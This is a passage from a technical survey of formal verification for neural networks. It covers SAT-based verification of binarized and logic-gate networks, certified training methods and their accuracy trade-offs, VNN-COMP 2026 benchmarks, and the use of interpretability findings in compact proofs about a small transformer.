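On the small networks trained without regard to robustness, balanced zeros sped up solving by two to five orders of magnitude. MiniSat, RoundingSat and the general-purpose solver Z3 were also faster on the balanced version of a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so the improvement comes from the network and does not depend on one solver's methods.

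Balance was not enough for a larger digit network. The table compares four ways of training it, each tested on 40 images with a limit of one hour per image. The threshold is the number b in the constraint "y is true if and only if at most b of these literals are true".

| Training | Accuracy | Average threshold | Average time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small weights cut off | 99.1% | 115 | 2,522 s | 68% |
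| Balanced zeros | 98.9% | 119 | 2,595 s | 70% |
| Small weights cut off, thresholds penalized | 95.6% | 4.3 | 886 s | 20% |
| Balanced zeros, thresholds penalized | 96.9% | 3.8 | 0.7 s | 0% |

The last two networks were trained with a penalty on every threshold above 5. The penalty works because a neuron with threshold b must be false once b + 1 of its literals are true. That takes 120 true literals at a threshold of 119, but only four at a threshold of 3. At b = 0, the neuron is an ordinary logic gate that is true if and only if none of its literals are true, so the penalty in effect pushes neurons towards being gates.

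The third network had a low average threshold but was slower to verify than the fourth. Jia and Rinard attribute this to large thresholds in individual neurons. One neuron in the third network had a threshold of 146, while the maximum in the fourth was 22. On networks trained to resist attacks, the penalty sped up verification by a further factor of thousands or more.

These experiments are evidence against continuous arithmetic being the main source of difficulty. All four networks in the table are Boolean, were trained by gradient descent, and perform the same task with similar accuracy. Yet the solver timed out on most images for two of them and needed less than a second on average for another. Jia and Rinard also observe that earlier verifiers for binarized networks had scaled even worse than those for real-valued ones, so removing continuous arithmetic had not helped by itself.

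The results don't fully support the opposite view either. Designers had to help by changing the training, but a few general pressures on the weights were enough. Nobody divided the networks into modules, stated what any neuron was for or chose a property in advance. At least for small image classifiers, changes to training can help verification without the kind of understanding that the Core i7 team needed.

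### The cost in accuracy

These restrictions clearly reduce performance on CIFAR-10, but the digit tasks are too easy to show the effect. The table compares the binarized networks with real-valued networks of the same architecture, which other researchers had also trained to be easy to verify. "Proved robust" is the percentage of test images that the network is proved to classify correctly under every allowed change.

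| Change allowed per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Binarized, small | 46.6% | 26.1% | 0.03 s |
| 2/255 | Binarized, large | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.18 s |
| 2/255 | Real-valued, small | 61.1% | 45.9% | 66 s |
| 2/255 | Real-valued, large | 61.4% | 41.4% | 366 s |
| 8/255 | Binarized, small | 37.8% | 18.9% | 0.03 s |
| 8/255 | Binarized, large | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.18 s |
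| 8/255 | Real-valued, small | 40.5% | 20.3% | 61 s |
| 8/255 | Real-valued, large | 42.8% | 19.8% | 422 s |

Jia and Rinard describe the proved accuracy as comparable to that of real-valued networks in most cases. That is fair for changes of 8/255, but at 2/255 the best binarized network is more than 15 points behind. The figures for the real-valued networks come from an earlier paper, which tested the large ones on only 1,000 images. Some of the queries on those large networks timed out, while none did on the binarized networks.

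Part of the loss of accuracy comes from training for robustness, which lowers accuracy in real-valued networks too. The threshold penalty lowers it further. A large CIFAR-10 network trained without regard to robustness reached 67.5 per cent accuracy with balanced zeros alone and 63.2 per cent with the penalty added. In one trained to resist changes of 8/255, the penalty lowered accuracy by 13 to 19 points, depending on its strength, but also made the network more resistant to attack.

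Researchers often estimate a network's robustness by running an attack that follows its gradients and counting the images that survive, but this estimate can be too high. On one binarized CIFAR-10 network, 22.8 per cent of images survived the attack, but the solver showed that only 11.1 per cent were robust. The attack missed adversarial examples because the network's sign function has no useful gradient. Jia and Rinard improved the gradients used in training. They also used the solver to produce counterexamples late in training, which was practical only because each query took a fraction of a second. This narrowed the gap, with 26.4 per cent of images surviving the attack and 22.6 per cent robust.

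Some complicated properties are also easy to state as a Boolean formula. In one test, a pair of digit-recognition networks rejected any image on which they disagreed, so a successful attack had to lead both to the same wrong answer. The formula contained both networks, and the solver took an average of 0.003 seconds. Attacks could succeed on 17 per cent of images, compared with 22 per cent for the better network alone.

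On CIFAR-10, binarized networks have not overtaken real-valued ones as the kind that people can verify exactly, which seemed possible in 2020. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, real-valued networks now reach proved accuracies of 66 per cent for changes of 2/255 and 35 per cent for changes of 8/255. The binarized networks of 2020 still have the advantage in speed. They are also more exact, because their hidden layers count in whole numbers, which leaves little room for the rounding errors that can undermine proofs about real-valued networks.

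### Traffic signs in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition included three binarized networks that recognize German traffic signs. They have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, nearly all of them binary. Two classify about 95 and 96 per cent of signs correctly, and the third, which has only binary parameters, classifies 82 per cent correctly. The benchmark tests each network on three images with five sizes of perturbation, for a total of 45 queries, and allows up to 480 seconds for each.

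α,β-CROWN decided 36 of the 45 queries, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. All these answers were counterexamples. No tool proved a single property, and no other entrant decided any query. Some or all of the nine queries left over may be false as well, so the score does not show how many proofs the tools missed. But α,β-CROWN proved 18 properties of VGG-16, which has about 80 times as many parameters as the largest of these networks, so size cannot be the explanation.

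The sign function is a likely cause. When a ReLU's input ranges from -0.01 to 0.01, two straight lines can enclose its graph and stay within 0.005 of each other. Over the same range, the sign function jumps from -1 to +1, so any two enclosing lines must be at least 2 apart at the jump. Shrinking the input region makes the error from an unstable ReLU very small, but an unstable sign neuron keeps its full uncertainty until the verifier splits it. The methods that work best on real-valued networks therefore lose much of their advantage on binarized ones.

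These results do not show how well a SAT solver would perform, because the leading tools are built for continuous arithmetic and MiniSat with counting constraints was not entered. The designers of the traffic-sign networks also chose their architectures for accuracy and efficiency, and did not use the sparsity and low thresholds that had made the 2020 networks easy to verify.

### More than one bit per number

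Many networks on phones and other small devices are quantized, meaning they store weights and activations as small whole numbers, commonly eight bits each. A quantized network is a finite Boolean circuit too, so an exact formula exists for it. In 2018 Narodytska and her co-authors noted that their approach could in principle handle any fixed number of bits, but expected it to scale even less well.

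Counting constraints grow much larger when activations and weights can take more than two values. Jia and Rinard represent a pixel that can take several values by a row of Boolean variables, where the number of true variables equals the pixel's value. A value from 0 to 3 takes three variables, and a value from 0 to 255 takes 255. Narodytska and colleagues handle a weight of 2 by counting the same variable twice. If both methods were used together, a connection with an eight-bit activation and a weight of 100 would add 25,500 literals to the neuron's count, while a binarized connection adds one.

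Ordinary binary numbers are more compact. A weight of 5 times an input x is 4x + x, which takes one shift and one addition, and an eight-bit weight needs only a few such additions. But the neuron then becomes a large tree of adders, like the part of a multiplier that sums the partial products. SAT solvers do badly at comparing two such circuits when they add the same terms in different orders. A robustness query involves only one network, so it need not be as hard as comparing two multipliers. Still, the solver would have to reason about carries between bits as well as the network, and a single false literal would rarely determine any other values.

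Going from one bit to eight therefore brings back much of the arithmetic that binarization removed, and the solver still has no real-valued bounds. A verifier for quantized networks could compute such bounds and use the exact integer formula only for the cases that the bounds cannot settle. Its proofs would then apply to the integers that the device uses.

### Networks trained as logic gates

If neurons that resemble gates are easier to verify, one could train a network of gates from the start. In a logic gate network, each node takes two inputs and computes one of the 16 Boolean functions of two variables, such as "and" or "exclusive or". Gradient descent does not work directly on a choice among 16 separate functions, so during training each node computes a weighted mixture of all of them, with "a and b" replaced by the product ab and "a or b" by a + b - ab. After training, each node keeps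 only the function with the largest weight.

A network of two-input logic gates is a circuit. Each gate has four possible input combinations, and each combination takes one clause, so 100,000 gates need at most 400,000 clauses. In an "and" or "or" gate, one known input can determine the output. Counting is necessary only at the end, where the network adds up the gates that vote for each class.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, encoded such networks for a SAT solver and tested them on five datasets. They checked global robustness and fairness, and concluded that the networks are easy to verify and still predict well. Global robustness requires similar inputs to receive the same answer anywhere in the input space, not only near a chosen example. Definitions usually exempt inputs that the network classifies with little confidence, since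 every useful classifier has to change its answer somewhere. Fairness can mean that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, receive the same decision.

Both properties compare two runs of one network, so the formula contains two copies of it, much like a miter. Sparse gates make this formula much easier to simplify. After four layers, a gate depends on at most 16 inputs. If the protected attribute is not among them, the gate has the same value in both copies, and an equivalence checker can immediately merge the two copies of the gate. In a dense binarized network, almost every neuron depends on every input, even in the first layer, so the checker could merge almost nothing.

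Logic gate networks are closer to chips than any other kind of trained model, and hardware tools can work on them without translation. But they have no designer who can explain what a group of gates is for, and in the usual method even the wiring between gates is random and stays fixed during training. Solvers fail on hash functions and multipliers, which also consist of small gates, so using two-input nodes doesn't guarantee that verification stays easy as the networks grow. Good results on five datasets are encouraging, but the time needed to verify larger networks trained on harder tasks would be better evidence of whether the approach scales.

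## Training real-valued networks to be easier to verify

Changes in training make binarized and logic gate networks easier to verify, but these networks give up real-valued arithmetic. Researchers have looked for a similar benefit in ordinary ReLU networks. Training lowers a number called the loss, which normally measures how badly the network does on its task. Developers can add other quantities to the loss, including some that predict how much work a verifier will have.

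### Rewarding stable neurons

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt. Xiao and colleagues began with a digit classifier that had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images altered to fool it. With an hour per image, a complete verifier proved the classifier robust on only 19 of the first 100 test images. They then trained with a penalty on large weights and set the smallest weights to zero. With two minutes per image, the verifier proved robustness on 89 per cent of all 10,000 test images. Accuracy fell only from 99.17 to 98.99 per cent.

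Their next step was to reduce the number of unstable neurons. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, they added to the loss

-tanh(1 + l·u),

where tanh is a smooth function that rises from -1 to 1. The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. With l = -1 and u = 2, the term is about 0.76. If training moves the range to between 0.5 and 3.5, the term falls to about -0.99. A plain count of unstable neurons would not work as a penalty, because it doesn't change when a weight changes slightly and so gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

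Removing ten unstable neurons can cut the maximum number of cases to check by a factor of about a thousand. Measured speedups were smaller. On digits, a network with 84 per cent fewer unstable neurons was 65 times faster to verify and one percentage point less accurate. With weaker penalties that reduced accuracy by less than half a point, verification was 4 to 13 times faster. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.6 to 3.7 times faster, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier for those images may need more unstable neurons.

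A network can become easier to verify without becoming more robust. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, the stability term raised the share of images proved robust from 7.1 to 20.3 per cent, because the verifier finished more often within its two-minute limit. But accuracy fell from 50.7 to 40.5 per cent, and the share of images still classified correctly under attack fell from 31.3 to 26.8 per cent.

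### Training on guaranteed bounds

Interval-bound training runs a simple verifier during training. For each training image, the program propagates intervals through the network to get a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, which is the correct label's score minus a rival's. It then computes the loss from this bound instead of the actual margin.

With two labels, the usual loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e^(-m)). Suppose an image has a margin of 3, an attack finds an allowed change that lowers it to 1, and the intervals guarantee only that it never falls below -1.

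| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3 | 0.05 |
| Image found by the attack | 1 | 0.31 |
| Interval bound | -1 | 1.31 |

The true worst-case loss lies between 0.31 and 1.31. Adversarial training minimizes the lower bound, while interval-bound training minimizes the upper bound. Once the upper bound drops below ln 2 (about 0.69), the guaranteed margin is positive and the intervals alone prove the image robust.

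This pressure also reduces accuracy. If every input to a neuron can change by up to ε, the neuron's weighted sum can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Training can narrow the intervals by shrinking those weights, but the network needs large enough weights to distinguish classes.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed a compromise called MTL-IBP, which mixes the two losses:

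L = (1 - α)·L_attack + α·L_interval.

In the example, L is 0.31 + α. (This α is unrelated to the slopes in α,β-CROWN.) For changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best values of α were between 0.001 and 0.01, so the interval loss had very little weight. For changes of 8/255, the best value was about 0.5.

The right α also depends on the verifier that will check the finished network. De Palma and colleagues expect less precise verifiers to need a larger α, and accuracy fell steadily as α rose. A more precise verifier therefore lets developers keep more of the network's accuracy, even if they use it only after training.

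De Palma and colleagues estimated the true worst-case loss with branch and bound, and found that choosing α to bring L closer to this estimate did not reliably give better networks. Tighter bounds do not reliably help during training either. The leading methods use plain intervals, which are among the loosest bounds, because tighter ones make the loss harder to minimize.

### Accuracy and proofs in 2026

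The table shows the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust.

| Training | Accuracy, 2/255 | Proved, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Proved, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability training, 2018 | 61.12 | 45.93 | 40.45 | 20.27 |
| Interval bounds, 2021 | 66.84 | 52.85 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| MTL-IBP, 2023 | 80.11 | 63.24 | 53.35 | 35.44 |
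| Interval bounds, retuned in 2026 | 71.40 | 55.54 | 52.59 | 35.09 |
| MTL-IBP, competition network, 2026 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 57.19 | 35.49 |
| MTL-IBP, wider competition network, 2026 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 57.74 | 34.60 |

The last two rows describe four of the six networks used for the hard certified-training instances in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.58 per cent of images for the narrower network at 2/255 and on 14.33 per cent for the wider one. If the networks were robust on all of those images, their true robust accuracy would be 72.6 and 74.6 per cent. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though the verifier proved robustness for nearly six percentage points fewer of its images.

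When every pixel could change by up to 8/255, the verifier timed out on less than 1.5 per cent of images, so even a perfect verifier could prove few more of them robust. The networks themselves fail on most images at that perturbation size.

Ordinary training produces image classifiers with more than 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The certified network with the most proofs is less accurate by at least 11 points at 2/255 and 37 points at 8/255. Part of the gap is due to size, since certified training mostly uses a seven-layer network and the best ordinary classifiers are much larger. Results are much weaker on harder tasks. On a version of ImageNet with downscaled images, the best network in De Palma and colleagues' comparison classified 22.7 per cent of images correctly and was proved robust on 13.3 per cent, for changes of only 1/255.

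Published progress partly reflects how much each method was tuned. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note that researchers usually report one network per method, although each method can trade accuracy against proofs. They ran an automated search over 300 training configurations for each method and test, and compared the best trade-offs. Older methods did much better than their published results, with CROWN-IBP gaining nearly six points of accuracy at 2/255.

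Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at 8/255 has stalled. Proved accuracy in the table has hardly moved since 2021, although ordinary accuracy has risen by about eight points. The stall may be specific to interval-based training of ReLU networks. SortNet, an architecture designed to resist small changes to its input, had already reached 40.4 per cent proved accuracy and 54.8 per cent ordinary accuracy in De Palma and colleagues' comparison.

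The published numbers are also somewhat too high, because researchers often choose training settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images instead, the trade-offs were worse in every comparison at 2/255 and in almost every one at 8/255. The competition networks come from the same training library, so the same caution may apply to them.

Complete verification still takes a lot of computing time, even for networks produced by certified training. Checking the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and led to the same conclusions about which methods were best. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that can be verified quickly and stop using ever longer time limits to gain a few more proofs.

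### The same architecture trained in different ways

One competition benchmark isolates the effect of training. Its nine networks have the same architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons, and cover three sets of images and three kinds of training (ordinary, interval-bound and set-based). The time limit is only 30 seconds per property, to encourage fast verification.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff introduced the third kind in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024). During training, their program computes a zonotope that encloses every output the allowed changes to an image can produce. The loss depends on the zonotope's position and size. Each possible output gets its own gradient, and these gradients can point towards the centre, so training shrinks the whole set instead of only improving its worst point.

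Koller and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network in four ways. One of them, SABR, applies interval bounds to a small box around the result of an attack. They counted an image as proved only if a single zonotope pass proved it without splitting into cases. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Training | Accuracy | Survived attack | Proved in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
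| Adversarial | 82.96 | 67.35 | 0.00 |
| Interval bounds | 46.54 | 42.13 | 36.83 |
| SABR | 54.20 | 48.04 | 39.96 |
| Set-based | 63.87 | 55.17 | 37.79 |

On all four image datasets in the study, the adversarially trained network was the most accurate and the hardest to fool, but a single pass proved nothing about it. A separate measurement on digits suggests that the enclosures of its possible outputs were too loose. By the paper's measure of size, they averaged 276, compared with 4.8 for the network trained on interval bounds and 1.9 for the set-based one. Training can therefore make a network robust to attack without making its enclosures tight.

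On CIFAR-10, set-based training kept more accuracy than interval-bound training and produced a similar number of proofs. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, set-based training produced almost no proofs, while interval-bound training produced them for 2.9 per cent of cases.

These figures depend heavily on the verifier. A complete verifier could prove some images robust for the adversarially trained network, as Xiao and colleagues' 19 digits show. Kaulen and colleagues also trained with SABR at 2/255, but they used a larger network, extensive tuning and branch and bound, and reached 82.0 per cent accuracy with 64.1 per cent proved. The single pass is faster, and Koller and colleagues used it to check 10,000 digits in about half an hour.

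### Making a network harder without changing its function

Certified training changes both the function that a network computes and the weights that represent it, so its results don't show how much each change affects verification. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, changes only the representation. Given a network and a property, it makes stable neurons unstable to produce an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify. The 2026 competition used it to generate new instances from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu.

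A single neuron is enough to show how this can work. Suppose its input z lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always active and its output is exactly z. For every number z,

z = 2 + ReLU(z - 2) - ReLU(2 - z).

Replacing z with the right-hand side leaves the network's output the same on every input. But z - 2 lies between -1 and 1, so both new neurons are unstable. If the verifier encloses each of them between straight lines, with a slope of 1/2 for the lower line, it can establish only that the result lies between z - 1/2 and z + 1/2. It can recover the exact value by considering z ≥ 2 and z < 2 separately. Rewriting a hundred neurons this way can create 2^100 combinations of such cases.

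Any property that holds for one network also holds for the other, so the extra difficulty comes entirely from the representation. Logic optimization similarly made multipliers harder to verify by hiding their adders. A verifier that recognized this particular pattern could undo the rewriting, much as the multiplier tools search for half adders.

The result also means that when every current tool fails to verify a trained network, the function it computes is not necessarily hard to verify, because that function may have a much easier representation. ReluSplitter does not show that such a representation exists for a given network, or how to find it. Removing complications introduced by training may be very hard, even though adding them is easy.

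### Lattice networks

Some representations allow much faster algorithms than a general-purpose verifier uses. A two-level lattice network starts from a list of linear functions and arranges them in groups, which can overlap. Its output is

f(x) = max over groups G of [ min over ℓ in G of ℓ(x) ].

This form can express any function that a ReLU network computes, although it may need an enormous number of linear functions.

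An input violates the property f(x) ≤ t if all the functions in some group are above t at that input. For each group, this condition is a set of linear inequalities, and linear programming can check whether they have a solution. A network with 64 groups therefore needs at most 64 checks, however many inputs it has.

The opposite property, f(x) ≥ t, is much harder. An input violates it if every group contains a function below t. This condition is an "and" of "or"s, like a SAT formula. The clause "a or not b or c" becomes a group with the functions 1 - a, b and 1 - c, each of which is below 1/2 when its literal is true. The property f(x) ≥ 1/2 then holds for all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

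Even this direction is manageable when there are few inputs. With two inputs, each linear function equals t along a line, and 64 such lines divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions. Within a region, each function stays either above t or below it, so the verifier can check the regions one by one.

James Ferlez proposed lattice networks as a competition benchmark to compare such special algorithms with general verifiers. The networks have two inputs and between 8 and 64 linear functions. Storing 64 of these functions takes only 192 numbers, plus a list of the groups. Ferlez converts each network into an ordinary ReLU network that computes the same function, so that general verifiers can handle it. The conversion hides the structure that made the network easy to verify, and the largest converted networks have 67 million parameters, mostly zeros.

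Ferlez generated these networks at random, so they provide no evidence of how well a trained lattice network would perform. Developers could train the linear functions by gradient descent. With thousands of pixels as inputs, however, there would be far too many regions to list, and only properties of the first kind would remain easy to verify.

### A limit of interval bounds

Training cannot remove all the looseness in interval bounds. Xiao and colleagues give a small example where the bounds are loose even though every neuron is stable. For an input x between 0 and 1, two neurons output x + 2 and 2 - x. Their sum is always 4, but interval bounds only place it between 3 and 5.

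For a network with one input and one hidden layer, the interval for the output is always at least as wide as the total distance the output moves, up and down, as the input x increases, whatever the weights. Each ReLU's output either never falls or never rises as x increases, so the width of its range equals the total distance it moves. The interval for the network's output is as wide as the sum of these distances, each multiplied by the absolute value of the neuron's output weight, and the output cannot move further than that sum.

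As x goes from -1 to 1, the function |x| falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, a total change of 2. Any such network that computes it therefore has an output interval at least 2 wide, although the true range is 1 wide. For a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back ten times, the interval is at least 20 wide. More neurons or better training cannot lower this minimum unless the function changes.

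A second hidden layer can help. The network

y = 1 - ReLU(1 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x))

also computes |x| for x between -1 and 1, and its interval there is exactly 0 to 1. But for x between -1/2 and 1/2 the interval is still 0 to 1, while the true range is 0 to 1/2. The extra layer gives an exact bound for one region and a loose one for another.

Developers can also train with intervals and then verify with a stronger method. In this example, a verifier that splits on the sign of x finds the exact range. MTL-IBP does this at 2/255, giving the interval loss a weight of at most about 1 per cent and verifying the trained network with branch and bound.

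### Choosing the property before training

Interval-bound training, MTL-IBP and the stability term all compute ranges for a particular set of input changes, so the developer must choose that set before training. A network trained for small changes to every pixel may not be easy to verify for rotations or for a dent in a car door. Kaulen and colleagues note that their findings may not hold for other kinds of change. Intel's team, by contrast, could write specifications for a processor whose designers had paid little attention to verification.

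Sparse weights help more generally, since they simplify a verifier's calculations whatever property it has to prove. Verifiers can also find some of the stability they need without changing the training. Duong and colleagues, for example, check during the search for neurons whose phase has become fixed. However, verifiers cannot create stability that the network lacks.

In control systems, developers often know the property before they start. The competition's drone controller comes with a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose steady decrease proves that the drone settles into stable flight. The developers trained the controller and this function together using a method designed for verification. Another benchmark covers nine control tasks and includes a network for each that certifies safety before and after fine-tuning. It also comes with tools that use the verifier to guide training.

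These methods make networks tractable to verify, as circuit designers do for circuits. Unlike circuit designers, however, they do not provide modules with known functions, so a verifier still has to treat the network as one large calculation unless someone finds such modules after training.

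## Structure found inside trained networks and its use in proofs

Training might produce modules even when it isn't designed to. Researchers have searched trained networks for such structure at several scales, from large groups of neurons down to single weights, and in a few cases they have used what they found in proofs.

### Clusters in the weights

One way to look for modules is to treat a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as links of different strengths. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) divided each network into groups of neurons and measured how cleanly they separate with

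n-cut = sum over groups C of (strength of links leaving C) / (total strength of link ends in C).

A low n-cut means the network divides into clear groups. The earlier graph of two triangles joined by one edge has an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Splitting a dense network at random into four equal groups gives an n-cut of about 3.

A network with many zero weights has some grouping by chance. The study therefore compared each trained network with 320 shuffled copies, which had the same weights in each layer but in random positions. Every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clusterable than all its shuffles. The same was true of two-thirds of the networks trained on handwritten digits and one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10. Half of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all their shuffles. A later version of the work, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021),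 found that large classifiers trained on ImageNet were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles.

Training therefore often produces groups of neurons, but the groups are weak. The 2020 study calls trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Even clear groups might not help a verifier, since SAT formulas with strong community structure can be hard to solve. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) also warns that modularity in graph theory differs from the functional modularity that engineers build. A cluster of neurons may have strong internal links but no job that someone can state, unlike an engineer's module.

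### Circuits in sparse transformers

Another approach starts from a task and looks for the part of the network that performs it, called a circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models in which most weights had to be zero, then pruned each model as far as they could while it still performed a simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss in predicting text. When the researchers removed only the circuit from a model, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

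The two kinds of model predicted text about equally well, so the smaller circuits are not just a sign of a weaker model. Sparsity still reduces capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) claims only that such models retain "some language modeling capability", a much weaker claim than that they match the dense models companies deploy. The same paper examined single weights in a sparse model trained on code, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. It found that a person can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense ones.

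Zero weights made binarized networks much faster to verify, so sparse transformers may be easier to verify too. The circuit experiments don't test this, because they measured circuit size, not proof time. They also tested each circuit on examples of the task, whereas a proof would have to bound the effect of every weight outside the circuit on every input the proof covers.

The OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense model. People could then use the sparse model to study the dense one. But a proof about the sparse model would apply to the dense one only if someone could also bound how far the two can differ.

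### What single neurons do

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that weak tools and misread evidence led many interpretability researchers to believe for years that the neurons of dense models were too muddled to study one by one. That evidence included a well-known neuron in an image classifier that fired for both cat faces and car fronts, and a 2023 OpenAI project that rated only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons as interpretable. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job and about 7 per cent had two related jobs.

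Many jobs that look unrelated grew out of one another. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model contributes the name "John" for two unrelated kinds of prompt, those about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and those about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to that fact.

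Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are extra models that researchers train to split a network's activations into simpler parts.

A plausible explanation of a network is weak evidence, because several standard methods also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, therefore tested whether descriptions of neurons predict behaviour. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each. Given the description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy,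 though random text is an easy comparison. The descriptions also allowed a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is more impressive.

### From a description to a bound

A description of a network can be good enough for a person studying it but useless in a proof. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. Someone studying the model can therefore ignore most of these neurons most of the time. But a proof has to bound the effect of the other 3,776 on the worst input, even if that input never appears in ordinary text.

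Suppose 10,000 neurons each add an unexplained amount between -0.01 and 0.01 to a score. If the amounts are independent and evenly spread over that range, their sum is typically about 0.6 in size, but in the worst case it is 100. If the right answer leads by 5 points, an observer would reasonably ignore these neurons, but a proof that uses only their ranges would fail.

Larger models may widen this gap. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The falling share supports Cammarata's optimism about understanding large models, but the length of a proof is more likely to depend on the number of neurons needed.

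A verifier can also use structure that has no meaning to a person. A stable neuron makes verification easier whether or not anyone knows what the neuron detects. In the two-neuron network, the bound h1 + h2 ≤ 2 was enough for the proof, although it describes no recognizable concept.

### Proving that a small transformer finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of how a network works internally to construct a proof about its performance. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention layer with a single head and no ReLU neurons. For each network, they wanted to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

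The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it becomes 64 times longer with each extra number in the sequence.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks solve the task. Attention takes a weighted average over the four positions, and a number that is larger by one gets about 3.4 times as much weight. In the sequence 62, 62, 62, 63, the 63 gets 3.4/(3 + 3.4) of the weight, or about 53 per cent. The network then copies the numbers it attends to into its output scores, so the largest usually gets the highest score.

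The next proof uses only part of this. Because attention averages, the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. These contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence 10, 25, 40, 7, they include 10, 10, 40, 7 and 25, 25, 40, 7. There are only about 64^3 combinations of three numbers to check, and the program can compute the parts they share only once. This "cubic" proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than brute force. It guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy, slightly less than the true figure, because it counts a sequence as wrong whenever the network fails on any of its simpler sequences.

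Still shorter proofs cannot check every combination of three numbers. They rely on the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size, so a number far below the maximum gets almost no weight. A single worst-case bound can then cover all such numbers together. A separate worst-case bound covers the small effect that the last number has on the output without passing through attention.

The worst cases for two parts of a network can require different values of the same variable. Suppose one part contributes -10y and another contributes 10y + z, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The sum is z, so it is never below 0. Minimizing each part separately gives -10 (at y = 1) and 0 (at y = 0), for a lower bound of -10. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average effect of y, which is 10y + 1/2, from the second part into the first. The first part becomes -10y + 10y + 1/2 = 1/2, and the second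 becomes z - 1/2, which has a minimum of -1/2. The bound is then 1/2 - 1/2 = 0, which is exact.

| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic, with the averaging step | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, without it | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | 67.5% | 4 million |
| Sub-cubic, attention and direct effect bounded more cheaply | 28.3% | 2 million |

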